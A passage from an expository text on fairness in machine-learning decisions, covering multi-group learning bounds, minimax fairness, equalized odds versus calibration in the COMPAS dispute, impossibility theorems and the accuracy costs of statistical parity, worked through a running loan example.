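The table shows how the number of training examples grows as the margin $\varepsilon$ or the smallest group's share $\gamma$ shrinks, leaving out logarithmic factors.

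| Method | Examples needed grow like |
|---|---|
| Rothblum and Yona | $1/(\varepsilon^8\gamma)$ |
| PREPEND | $1/(\varepsilon^3\gamma^2)$ |
| Sleeping experts | $1/(\varepsilon^2\gamma)$ |
| Okoroafor, any groups | $1/(\varepsilon^2\gamma^2)$ |
| Okoroafor, few groups per person | $1/(\varepsilon^2\gamma)$ |

Halving the margin therefore takes 256 times as much data with the first method, eight times as much with PREPEND and four times as much with the others. Okoroafor also proves a matching lower bound for a margin weighted by group size. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can reach that margin with less data, however much computing power it has. The last row applies if each person belongs to a limited number of groups that one can list. The routine then only has to train ordinary rules, without searching over groups.

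In another October 2026 paper, Sun and colleagues identify conditions under which a group's excess loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the amount of data. A hundred times as much data then cuts the excess loss to a hundredth instead of a tenth. One sufficient condition is that $\mathcal{H}$ contains the best possible rule for the group and that nobody's probability is too close to 0.5. The loan example meets this condition, since its probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 are all at least 0.1 away from 0.5. Users of their algorithm don't have to specify which groups meet the condition. Sun and colleagues also show that the increase in excess loss from having many groups, which grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups, is in general unavoidable.

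Earlier proofs of the fast rate assumed that every group has a rule that makes no errors on its members. *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (2026) gives the tightest known bounds under that assumption, but the assumption is unrealistic for lending, where a tenth of even the best applicants may default.

These formulas are more useful for showing how data needs grow than for estimating how much data a project needs. With a margin of 0.05 and a smallest group of 10%, the published guarantee for PREPEND requires more than 34 billion examples, even before the logarithmic factor. In practice, the methods can work with far less. Deng and Hsu tested PREPEND and a method of their own on twelve datasets from the US census, predicting income, employment and health coverage. Their method handles nested groups, such as a state's residents, those of one race, and the women among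 them, and refines its predictions from the broad groups to the narrow ones. It was consistently more accurate than a single rule trained on everyone and than rules trained only on each group's own data, and it was at least as accurate as PREPEND.

### Minimizing the worst group's error

Minimax fairness also concerns each group's loss, but it compares the groups with each other. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, look for the rule whose highest group loss is as low as possible:

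$$\min_{f}\ \max_{g}\ L(f \mid g).$$

*Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2022) describes the usual way to find it. The algorithm alternates between giving more weight to the groups with high losses and retraining the model on the reweighted data.

A rule that gives every group the lowest loss any available rule can achieve for it also minimizes the highest group loss. The converse is false, because minimax fairness doesn't restrict how a rule treats better-off groups as long as they stay better off. In the loan example, the minimax value is B's loss of 29%, and a lender who pointlessly refused 75 of A's best applicants would still attain it.

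The two criteria also differ when no available rule is best for every group. If the college is not allowed to use group membership, the lowest possible worst-group error is 50%. Reaching it lowers B's error rate from 80% to 50% but raises A's from 20% to 50%, and total errors rise from 260 to 500. No permitted rule satisfies per-group optimality, so the criterion cannot be used to decide whether to make that change.

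Minimax fairness is also a limit on how hard one can push for equal error rates. Dwork and colleagues consider an objective that mixes the total loss of two groups with the gap between them, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the gap:

$$(1-\lambda)(\ell_1+\ell_2) + \lambda\,|\ell_1-\ell_2| \;=\; 2\lambda \max\{\ell_1,\ell_2\} + (1-2\lambda)(\ell_1+\ell_2).$$

At $\lambda = 1/2$ the second term on the right vanishes and only the worse-off group's loss counts. Above that, the total loss has a negative weight, so the objective can improve when a group does worse. They imagine a teacher who plans a course with this objective. If no teaching could bring the weaker group up to the stronger one's level within a semester, the "best" course would deliberately mislead the stronger students. Minimax fairness avoids this result, and Diana and colleagues found real datasets on which it was strictly preferable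 to equalizing outcomes. *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) traces the idea to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of making the worst-off position as good as possible.

### Rules that no group would trade

Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, start from medicine, where the relevant principles are to do one's best for patients and to do no harm. They accept a separate rule $h_g$ for each group $g$ only if it meets two conditions. "Rationality" requires that $h_g$ be at least as accurate for the group as a pooled rule $h_0$ trained without group membership. "Envy-freeness" requires that it be at least as accurate for the group as any other group's rule:

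$$L(h_g \mid g) \le L(h_0 \mid g) \qquad\text{and}\qquad L(h_g \mid g) \le L(h_{g'} \mid g) \quad \text{for every other group } g'.$$

If people want accurate predictions, most members of a group then have no reason to conceal or lie about which group they belong to.

These conditions are weaker than per-group optimality because they compare a group's rule only with the pooled rule and the other groups' rules. If the lender approves everybody in A and in B, and its pooled rule does the same, neither group would gain by switching, although much better rules exist. The conditions are easier to check, however, because this requires comparing only a few rules instead of searching all of $\mathcal{H}$.

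A patient usually wants a correct diagnosis, but a loan applicant usually wants the loan. Similarly, Patty and Penn note in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) that a college applicant may prefer admission to an accurate decision, and a dangerous defendant may prefer a low risk score. They therefore define envy-freeness for individuals, which requires that nobody about to face a decision would rather belong to the other group. If people's preferences don't depend on their group, this version implies equal error rates. The lender's rule is envy-free about accuracy but fails this version, because someone who would repay has a 91% chance of approval in A and a 71% chance in B.

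### Small groups

Separate rules can harm the people they are meant to serve. Suppose the college's signal means the same in B as in A, so the pooled rule errs on 20% of both groups. The college has records of only five people from B, and uses them to decide whether to select members of B with the signal or those without it. Each record has an 80% chance of fitting the true pattern. About 6% of the time, at least three of the five contradict it, and the college adopts a rule that errs on 80% of B.

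Ustun and colleagues derive a sample size at which both of their conditions hold with high probability. The size depends on how much a group's own rule outperforms the alternatives in the training data. With four groups, 1,000 candidate rules, a lead of 10 percentage points and a 5% risk of failure, their formula gives about 47,000 people in each group. A lead of 5 points would require four times as many. Smaller samples may work well, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

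They propose splitting the population only where it seems safe. An algorithm divides people by one trait after another, trains rules for the resulting groups, and then uses fresh data to discard any set of rules in which some group would significantly prefer another rule to its own. On a dataset for diagnosing sleep apnea, one group gained 30.8 percentage points in accuracy over the pooled rule, and no group showed a significant loss. On COMPAS data for predicting arrests, ordinary separate training for six groups raised one group's accuracy by 11.5 points but violated the conditions three times. The cautious method used two rules instead of six and had no violations, but its largest gain was 2.2 points. Because the algorithm keeps a split unless the data show significant harm, it can miss harm to a very small group, which rarely reaches statistical significance.

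Another answer is to borrow data from other groups. Dwork and colleagues train each group's rule on its own members at full weight and on everybody else at a reduced weight, which depends on the group's size and on how similarly rules perform across groups. Large groups need no outside data. If there are 1,000 candidate rules, and the advantage of one rule over another differs by up to 10 percentage points between groups, then under their formula groups with fewer than about 2,100 records should borrow. Borrowing significantly improved results on a number of their datasets, and without it a single shared rule often did better than separate ones. Ustun and colleagues note that some groups in those experiments still ended up worse off.

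Even where learning works well, the guarantee is weakest for the smallest groups. In Tosh and Hsu's better bound, the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of examples from the group, so with 900 records from A and 100 from B, the margin for B is about three times as wide. Many methods give no guarantee for groups below a minimum size. Someone also has to record who belongs to which group, although *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) aims to provide preference guarantees without that information.

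## Equal error rates and calibration

Per-group optimality compares a rule with the best available rule for each group. Equalized odds, equal opportunity, predictive parity and calibration also use the outcome, but they compare the groups with one another. Equalized odds and equal opportunity compare people with the same outcome, predictive parity compares people who received the same decision, and calibration compares people with the same score.

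### What each criterion holds fixed

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equalized odds. Let $Y=1$ mean that a person has the positive outcome. The criterion requires

$$P(D=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) \;=\; P(D=1 \mid Y=y, A=b) \quad \text{for } y=1 \text{ and } y=0.$$

In lending, people who would repay must have the same chance of approval in both groups, and people who would default must also have the same chance in both groups. Equal opportunity, from the same paper, keeps only the first requirement ($y=1$), so approval rates for people who would default can differ between groups.

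Predictive parity holds the decision fixed. Among the people selected, the share with the positive outcome must be the same in every group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid D=1, A=a) \;=\; P(Y=1 \mid D=1, A=b).$$

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive predictions that are correct. Calibration within groups conditions on the score $S$ and requires $P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=a) = s$ for every score $s$ and group $a$. A looser version, suited to scores that are not probabilities, requires only that people with the same score have the same rate of positive outcomes in each group.

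In the loan example, a lender who approves the top two bands gets these results:

| Among | Share who | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who would repay | get approval (true positive rate) | 91.3% | 70.6% |
| People who would default | get approval (false positive rate) | 54.8% | 28.6% |
| Approved applicants | repay (PPV) | 78.8% | 72.0% |
| Refused applicants | would have repaid | 30.0% | 30.0% |
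| Applicants with a score of 0.6 | would repay | 60.0% | 60.0% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, yet the decisions violate equalized odds, equal opportunity and predictive parity. Refused applicants have the same outcome rate across groups only because they all come from the bottom band.

A real lender could check predictive parity from its own loan book, which covers everyone it approved. It could not check equalized odds or equal opportunity, because it doesn't observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid (the selective labels problem).

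Hardt and colleagues prefer equalized odds to statistical parity partly because a perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds. They also think it gives decision-makers the right incentive. A lender whose predictions are poor for one group can't leave that group with more mistakes, so it has a reason to collect better data.

### Same threshold, different rates

The lender holds A and B to the same standard, since the least reliable applicant it approves in each group has a 60% chance of repaying. The problem of infra-marginality is that the groups' error rates can still differ, because they average over everyone, including people far from the threshold, and the groups have different mixes of such people.

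Of A's 690 repayers, 450 are in the top band, 180 in the middle and 60 in the bottom. B's 510 repayers are split 180, 180 and 150. Refusing the bottom band therefore misses 8.7% of the repayers in A and 29.4% in B. The PPV also differs, because top-band applicants make up 500 of the 800 approvals in A but only 200 of the 500 in B. In *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) trace a common confusion to the difference between calibration, which concerns each score separately, and predictive parity, which pools all the people selected.

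With a shared threshold, the group with the higher base rate tends to have the higher false positive rate, but not always. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.4, while half of another group scores 0.6 and half scores 0.1. The first group has the higher base rate (40% against 35%), but at a threshold of 0.5 its false positive rate is zero and the second group's is 31%.

### Making the rates equal

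To equalize the rates, the lender has to treat people with the same score differently. Hardt and colleagues do this after training, by choosing a separate threshold for each group and deciding some cases at random where necessary. They look for the rule with the lowest loss among those that satisfy the criterion.

For a lender who counts both errors equally, that rule leaves decisions about B unchanged and lowers A's rates to match B's. The lender can do this by approving about 472 of the 500 people in A's top band and 103 of the 300 in its middle band, chosen by lottery. A then receives about 225 fewer loans and its errors rise from 230 to about 292. Nobody in B gains, so this is levelling down. It also violates per-group optimality for A unless the margin is more than six percentage points.

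To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender could either approve 352 of the 500 people in B's bottom band, which would add about 141 errors, or refuse 238 people in A's middle band, which would add about 48. A lender concerned only with minimizing errors would again choose the refusals, which make A worse off without helping B.

The cheapest way to reach predictive parity is to refuse 180 of B's middle-band applicants, which raises B's PPV to A's 78.8%. Group B, which already received fewer loans, then gets 320 instead of 500. Baumann and colleagues prove that, in some populations, the decision-maker's best rule under predictive parity selects the least promising members of one group and rejects the most promising.

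### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* used the scores of people charged in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. It counted scores of 5 and above as higher risk, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The positive outcome here is reoffending, and a positive prediction is a burden to the defendant. A false positive is someone labelled as higher risk who is not arrested again within the two years.

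| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Lower risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Lower risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were more likely to have been labeled lower risk. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants.

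Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS and now trades as Equivant, rejected that conclusion in Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*. Its defence was that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reanalysed ProPublica's data and found rearrest rates that broadly support this:

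| COMPAS category | White defendants rearrested | Black defendants rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

Where the rates differ, Black defendants were rearrested slightly more often than white defendants in the same category. If the score exaggerated Black defendants' risk of arrest relative to white defendants, we would expect them to have been rearrested less often.

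Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had merged the medium and high categories, but the choice of cutoff does not explain the disparity. When ProPublica counted only the high category, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives.

COMPAS was calibrated by race but not by sex. Among defendants it rated high risk, 47.5% of women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A judge who took the label to mean the same thing for both sexes would have overestimated the women's risk.

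Both sides used arrests as a proxy for crime. If arrests are biased, the error rates are unreliable, and a score calibrated for arrests can still overstate how much crime Black defendants commit.

### Why both sides' figures could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the base rate links the two sides' measures. Take a group of $n$ people with base rate $p$, and write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. The rule produces $n(1-p)\,\text{FPR}$ false positives and $np\,(1-\text{FNR})$ true positives. Among the people selected, the ratio of false to true positives is also $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$, so

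$$\frac{(1-p)\,\text{FPR}}{p\,(1-\text{FNR})} = \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

The loan example gives

$$\text{A:}\quad 2.226 \times 0.2698 \times 0.9130 = 0.548, \qquad \text{B:}\quad 1.041 \times 0.3889 \times 0.7059 = 0.286,$$

which match the false positive rates in the table.

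If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they can't have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, unless the rule finds no true positives or makes no false positives. If the lender raises its threshold to 0.8 and approves only the top band, predictive parity holds exactly, because 90% of approved applicants repay in each group. But the true positive rates are 65% in A and 35% in B, and the false positive rates are 16% in A and 4% in B.

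The base rates in ProPublica's table are 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Even if the PPV and the false negative rate had been equal across races, the identity implies that the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 1.63 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91. No correction to the software could have removed the disparity while keeping the PPVs equal and the predictions imperfect.

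### The theorem about scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that does not depend on a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- calibration within groups;
- balance for the positive class, which means that people with the positive outcome have the same average score in each group;
- balance for the negative class, which means the same for people without it.

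In the loan example, the scores are calibrated, but both kinds of balance fail. Repayers have an average score of 0.77 in group A and 0.62 in group B, while defaulters average 0.51 in A and 0.40 in B.

The theorem states that a score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. A short calculation shows why. Under calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate $p$. Let $x$ be the average score of people with the positive outcome and $z$ the average of people without it. Balance makes $x$ and $z$ the same in both groups, so each group must satisfy

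$$p = p\,x + (1-p)\,z, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p\,(1-x) = (1-p)\,z.$$

With two different values of $p$, both equations can hold only if $x=1$ and $z=0$. Everyone with the outcome then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, so prediction is perfect.

Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible, but they don't guarantee that a useful score will meet them. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the conditions are compatible by giving everyone the same score, which doesn't help a lender distinguish between applicants. In an example from de Raaij's notes, two groups both have a base rate of 50%, but repayment probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in one group and from 0.25 to 0.75 in the other. If a lender requires a probability above 0.75, it approves about 44% of the repayers in the first group and none in the second.

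Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Weakening calibration does not necessarily remove the conflict. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that the conflict remains for one weaker condition, but *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes another that is compatible with equalized odds.

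### When statistical parity and equalized odds agree

A group's selection rate is $p\,\text{TPR} + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}$, where TPR is the true positive rate. Under equalized odds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, so the selection rates differ by

$$(p_A - p_B)\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}).$$

Bargh and colleagues prove that this gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. In the second case, a person who would repay is no more likely to get a loan than one who would default, as when loans are assigned by lottery or everyone is approved.

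In their mortgage example, a model that selects 70% of the good borrowers and 30% of the bad ones in each group satisfies equalized odds. But 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers are good borrowers, so the model selects 43% of experienced workers and 34% of young ones. The gap in selection rates is smaller than the gap in base rates, as the formula implies for any imperfect rule. In the loan example, equalized odds at B's current error rates would reduce the approval gap from 30 percentage points to about 7.6. Equal opportunity alone is compatible with parity because it allows false positive rates to differ between groups.

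### Are unequal error rates unfair in themselves?

These theorems describe a moral dilemma only if fairness requires both calibration and equal error rates. Long (2021) argues in *Fairness in machine learning: Against false positive rate equality as a measure of fairness* that it does not. Any decision based on predictions exposes people to a risk of mistakes. Long considers a procedure fair if it sets thresholds that give proper weight to the interests of the people who bear that risk. On this view, calibration is necessary for fairness, but equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient.

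Long's main example is a caving trip that is dangerous for anyone over six feet tall. The organizer knows only each person's stride length, and a man and a woman with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall. In Long's figures, a single cutoff wrongly excludes 20 of the 100 women who are short enough and 40 of the 80 men who are short enough. To equalize those rates, the organizer would have to exclude some women while admitting men who were just as likely to be too tall. A court that wanted equal false positive rates from COMPAS would likewise have to detain white defendants with certain scores while releasing Black defendants with the same scores.

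Equal false positive rates require adjusting the thresholds in the same direction whether a positive decision helps or hurts the person receiving it. If a programme gave money to people at high risk of rearrest, equal false positive rates would still require a higher threshold for Black defendants, making it harder for them to get the money.

False positive rates also depend on whom the police arrest. If police in Broward County had arrested about 1,640 more Black people, all of whom scored low and did not reoffend, the Black false positive rate would have fallen to 23.5%, the same as the white rate. COMPAS would have looked fairer because of needless arrests, even though no one's score had changed.

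Hellman (2020) takes error rates more seriously in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that predictive parity concerns what to believe about someone, whereas fairness usually concerns how to treat them. How to treat people depends on which error is worse, and by how much. An airport accepts many needless searches to avoid missing one terrorist, but criminal courts follow the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. For COMPAS, the ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, which looks as if the courts had a different standard of proof for each race.

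But Hellman concedes that this appearance is misleading, because the rates cover everyone, not only people against whom the evidence is equally strong. The loan example confirms this, since the ratio is 6.3 in A and 0.97 in B even though the lender gives both errors the same weight in both groups. Hellman concludes that unequal ratios are a reason to suspect unfairness, such as biased data or a rule that compounds an earlier injustice, but are not unfair in themselves.

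Hellman therefore disagrees with Long less than their titles suggest, since Long does not think that COMPAS must be fair either. They still differ over calibration, where Long has the better argument. If the lender's scores understated how reliably B repays, a cutoff of 0.5 would hold B's applicants to a higher standard than A's, and a mistaken belief would lead to unequal treatment. On error rates, a result in Hardt and colleagues supports Hellman's cautious conclusion. They show that situations with different causes can produce identical statistics for groups, predictions and outcomes, even when one intuitively seems fair and the other doesn't, so no test that uses only those statistics can distinguish them.

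A more ambitious defence of equalized odds revises the criterion to compare people with the same actual qualifications. In lending, that could mean everyone whose real chance of repaying is at least 50%, whether or not they later repay. The lender in the loan example then meets the revised criterion, because its scores equal applicants' real chances and it approves everyone who qualifies, so infra-marginality is no longer an objection.

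The revised criterion matters when the evidence is worse than that. Suppose 40% of the people in the bottom band actually have a 0.6 chance of repaying, and the other 60% have only a 0.1 chance. The average is still 0.3, so the scores remain calibrated. But the lender now refuses 80 of A's 880 qualified applicants (9%) and 200 of B's 700 (29%). Defenders of the revised criterion regard this as unfair to the qualified people in B. Social disadvantage often leaves qualified people with evidence against them, such as a thin credit file or a spell of unemployment, and members of marginalized groups are more likely to be in this position.

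This complaint seems legitimate, and a calibration check would not reveal it. But it is hard to act on, because the lender cannot tell which people in the bottom band are reliable, and approving more of B's bottom band at random would mean treating applicants with the same score differently. Better evidence would help the qualified applicants in both groups, but until the lender has it, neither the lender nor an auditor can calculate how often the rule rejects them.

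## When the two criteria conflict and what parity costs

If per-group optimality must hold exactly, a single rule can satisfy both it and statistical parity only when the groups have equal approval rates under their respective best rules.

### When one rule meets both

The best rule for a group approves every applicant whose probability of repaying is above a threshold. That threshold depends on how much the lender loses from each kind of error, so whether the criteria agree depends on those losses as well as on the groups. If turning away a good borrower were two and a half times as bad as a default, the threshold in the loan example would fall from 0.5 to about 0.29. Approving everyone would then be optimal in both groups, and parity would hold even though their base rates differ by 18 percentage points.

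The two criteria can conflict even when base rates are equal. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, imagine a malicious decision-maker who wants to release every white defendant before trial. In both races 20% of defendants would reoffend, and the rule detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. Black defendants get scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, based on information such as prior arrests. The decision-maker ignores that information for white defendants and gives them all a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated in both groups and the threshold is the same, but only Black defendants go to jail. No rule based on these scores alone has a lower loss in either group, so the decisions satisfy per-group optimality if they are compared only with such rules. Using the ignored information would improve the decisions about white defendants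 and could also narrow the gap in detention rates.

The lender can meet both criteria if per-group optimality allows a large enough margin. Suppose the lender in the loan example refuses 200 of the 300 people in A's middle band and approves 100 of the 500 in B's bottom band. It then makes 600 loans in each group, and each group has 40 more expected errors than under its best rule. This satisfies parity exactly and per-group optimality with a margin of four percentage points, the smallest margin that allows exact parity.

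### The least error that parity allows

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under parity the two groups' error rates add up to at least the gap between their base rates. The proof is short. Suppose a rule selects a share $s$ of each group. In a group with base rate $p$, let $u$ be the share of members whom the rule wrongly selects and $v$ the share whom it wrongly refuses. Then $s - p = u - v$, so the group's error rate, $e = u + v$, is at least $|s-p|$. Adding the two groups gives

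$$e_A + e_B \;\ge\; |p_A - s| + |s - p_B| \;\ge\; |p_A - p_B|.$$

In the loan example, the two groups' error rates sum to at least 0.18, or 180 errors with 1,000 applicants in each group. The bound applies even to a lender who knows exactly who will repay. If that lender approved 60% of each group, it would refuse 90 good borrowers in A and approve 90 defaulters in B. A different approval rate could shift errors from one group to the other, but at least one group would always have an error rate of 9% or more.

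The bound is a minimum for total error, and it can be a poor guide to how much error parity adds. The lender's rule already has error rates of 23% and 29%, totaling 52%, without a parity requirement. The bound also doesn't account for group size. If B supplied only a tenth of the applicants, the lender with perfect knowledge could approve 69% of each group. It would make no mistakes in A and err on 18% of B, but its overall error rate would be 1.8%.

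Some designers try to achieve parity by removing information about group membership from the features before training a model. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that this can also remove all information about the outcome. This happens if the base rates differ and the resulting features reveal nothing about a person's group, either overall or among people with the same outcome.

### The most accurate rule under parity

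Let $w_1$ be the share of applicants in the group with the higher approval rate and $w_0$ the share in the other group. The lender can equalize the approval rates by raising the first group's threshold to $t_1$, lowering the second's to $t_0$, or both. Refusing someone who would repay with probability $t_1$, instead of approving them, adds $2t_1 - 1$ expected errors. Approving someone who would repay with probability $t_0$, instead of refusing them, adds $1 - 2t_0$.

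Closing the gap by one percentage point takes more people in a large group than in a small one, so the costs of doing it are in proportion to $w_1(2t_1-1)$ and $w_0(1-2t_0)$. At the best pair of thresholds these two costs are equal, since otherwise the lender could save errors by doing more of the cheaper thing and less of the dearer. If $k$ is their common value,

$$t_1 = \frac12 + \frac{k}{2w_1}, \qquad t_0 = \frac12 - \frac{k}{2w_0}.$$

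The lender raises $k$ from zero until the approval rates match. The formula comes from *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022), which also shows that it holds, with a smaller $k$, for a lender who only has to keep the gap between approval rates below some limit. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had already proved that the best rule under parity has a separate threshold for each group.

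The smaller group's threshold moves further. With nine applicants in A for every one in B and $k = 0.09$, the thresholds are 0.55 for A and 0.05 for B. The lender would then reject applicants in A with a 54% chance of repaying and lend to applicants in B with a 6% chance, because B has so few applicants.

### Levelling down in the loan example

Each group makes up half of the applicants in the loan example, so the thresholds are $0.5 + k$ for A and $0.5 - k$ for B. At $k = 0.15$, these are 0.65 and 0.35. The lender approves the top band in A and the top two bands in B, so it approves 500 people in each group. The table compares this with other rules.

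| Rule | Loans in A | Loans in B | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 800 | 500 | 230 | 290 | 520 |
| Parity, refusing A's middle band | 500 | 500 | 290 | 290 | 580 |
| Parity, refusing 200 in A and approving 100 more in B | 600 | 600 | 270 | 330 | 600 |
| Parity, approving 300 of B's bottom band | 800 | 800 | 230 | 410 | 640 |
| Ratio of 0.8, refusing 175 in A | 625 | 500 | 265 | 290 | 555 |

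Denying loans to A's 300 middle-band applicants adds 0.2 expected errors per person, or 60 in total. Approving 300 people from B's bottom band adds 0.4 per person, or 120. Leveling down therefore achieves parity with the fewest added errors. In A, 300 people lose their loans, including 180 who would have repaid, and nobody in B gains one. These figures depend on the recorded outcomes being correct, which a defender of parity may well dispute.

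Whether the lender levels up or down depends on the numbers. If B had only 400 applicants, in the same proportions, the lender would level up, because approving 120 more of them would add 48 errors, fewer than the 60 from levelling down. It would also lend more to B if some of B's applicants had a score of 0.45, because approving them would add only 0.1 errors each. Levelling down also requires that the lender be free to make fewer loans. If it had to make 1,300, parity would mean 650 in each group. B would gain 150 loans, A would lose 150, and total errors would rise by 90.

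Meeting the four-fifths rule, a ratio of 0.8, adds only 35 errors, but the way to do so with the fewest errors is still to refuse people in A. The lender also has to use a lottery, because it has 125 loans left for the 300 people in A's middle band, who all have the same score. Zeng and colleagues point out that the best rule has to randomize when many people are exactly at the threshold.

In this example, every refusal adds the same expected number of errors. Usually, each further refusal adds more as the gap closes. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) proved this for parity and several related criteria in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*. Suppose the scores in A's middle band were spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7. The lender would first refuse people who are almost as likely to default as to repay, which adds almost no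 expected errors. Reaching a ratio of 0.8 would then add about 20 errors, and going from there to exact parity would add about 40 more.

### Bail decisions in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues made an early attempt to measure, on real data, how much less violent crime is prevented under parity. They used ProPublica's records of 3,377 Black and white defendants, with arrest for a violent crime within two years as the outcome. Their own risk model, which left out race, ranked the defendants slightly better than COMPAS did. They then looked for the rules that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants, with and without a fairness constraint, and averaged the results over 100 random train-test splits.

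The single-threshold rule detained 39% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not later commit a violent crime, it detained 31% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The table gives the estimated downsides of removing such disparities. "Low risk" describes people whom the single-threshold rule would have released.

| Constraint | Detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime |
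|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

If the court detains 300 of 1,000 defendants under parity, about 51 of them would be low-risk people detained in place of riskier ones. Because the number of detainees is fixed, the court can't reach parity just by releasing more Black defendants. It also has to detain more white defendants. A county willing to detain fewer people overall would face a different tradeoff, between more crime and less detention.

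The 9% is a relative increase in violent crime by released defendants, as measured by arrests. The calculation treats all violent crimes as equally harmful and all detentions as equally burdensome, and it leaves out long-term effects. The figure is reasonable evidence that parity did noticeable harm in this county, but the amount of harm could be quite different elsewhere.

### When extra loans do harm

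If the lender levels up instead, the people who receive the extra loans may bear some of the harm. Liu and colleagues modelled how lending changes credit scores and plotted the average change in a group's scores against the share of the group that gets a loan. The curve rises while the lender is approving people who are likely to repay, then falls, and may drop below zero.

In the earlier example, where repayment raised a score by 50 points and default lowered it by 100, B's average score rose by 7 points when the lender approved 20% of the group and by 4 points when it approved 50%. The gain disappears at an approval rate of about 57%. If the lender achieves parity by approving 80% of B, the group's average score falls by 12.5 points.

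Liu and colleagues prove that parity causes this kind of harm when the disadvantaged group is small enough and lending to it at the other group's usual rate would lower its average score. Size matters because, according to the threshold formula, a profit-seeking lender meets parity mostly by changing its lending to the smaller group, where mistakes reduce its total profit less, however much they hurt the borrowers.

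Parity can also help the disadvantaged group. A bank loses the whole loan after a default but earns only interest after repayment, so Liu and colleagues assume that it turns away some people whose scores a loan would probably raise. A moderate increase in lending then benefits the group. The range in which parity helps is wider if the bank underestimates the group's scores, because it is then lending too little to begin with. Liu and colleagues also suggest a more direct approach, in which the bank maximizes the group's average score subject to a limit on lost profit. This avoids loans likely to do harm but requires a reliable model of how loans affect people.

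The effects of parity may change again over many rounds of lending. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulated repeated lending with 301,526 American credit scores. Without any constraint, the advantaged group became much better off and the disadvantaged group stagnated. Parity harmed the advantaged group at first, but both groups eventually became better off than the advantaged group had been at the start. This result depends heavily on the assumed dynamics, so it shows that short-term harm need not last but provides little evidence about how often it does.

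Valdrighi and colleagues compare two ways of giving weight to fairness. One penalizes the gap between the groups' refusal rates, and it can raise the advantaged group's threshold. The other penalizes the refusal rate of whichever group is worse off, and it rules out levelling down because it never lowers any group's approval rate. With the second penalty, a very small weight on fairness is a poor choice for everyone if borderline applicants in the disadvantaged group later cost the lender less when approved than when refused. With the first, the lender's later gains in the disadvantaged group must also outweigh its losses in the advantaged group. In their experiments with FICO data, small weights were poor choices for a lender whose costs came only from the loans it made.

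### How much disparity can fall for free

Many models are often about equally accurate but make different decisions about particular people, which researchers call model multiplicity. Some of these models have smaller gaps between groups' selection rates than others. This matters in United States law because a firm may have to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

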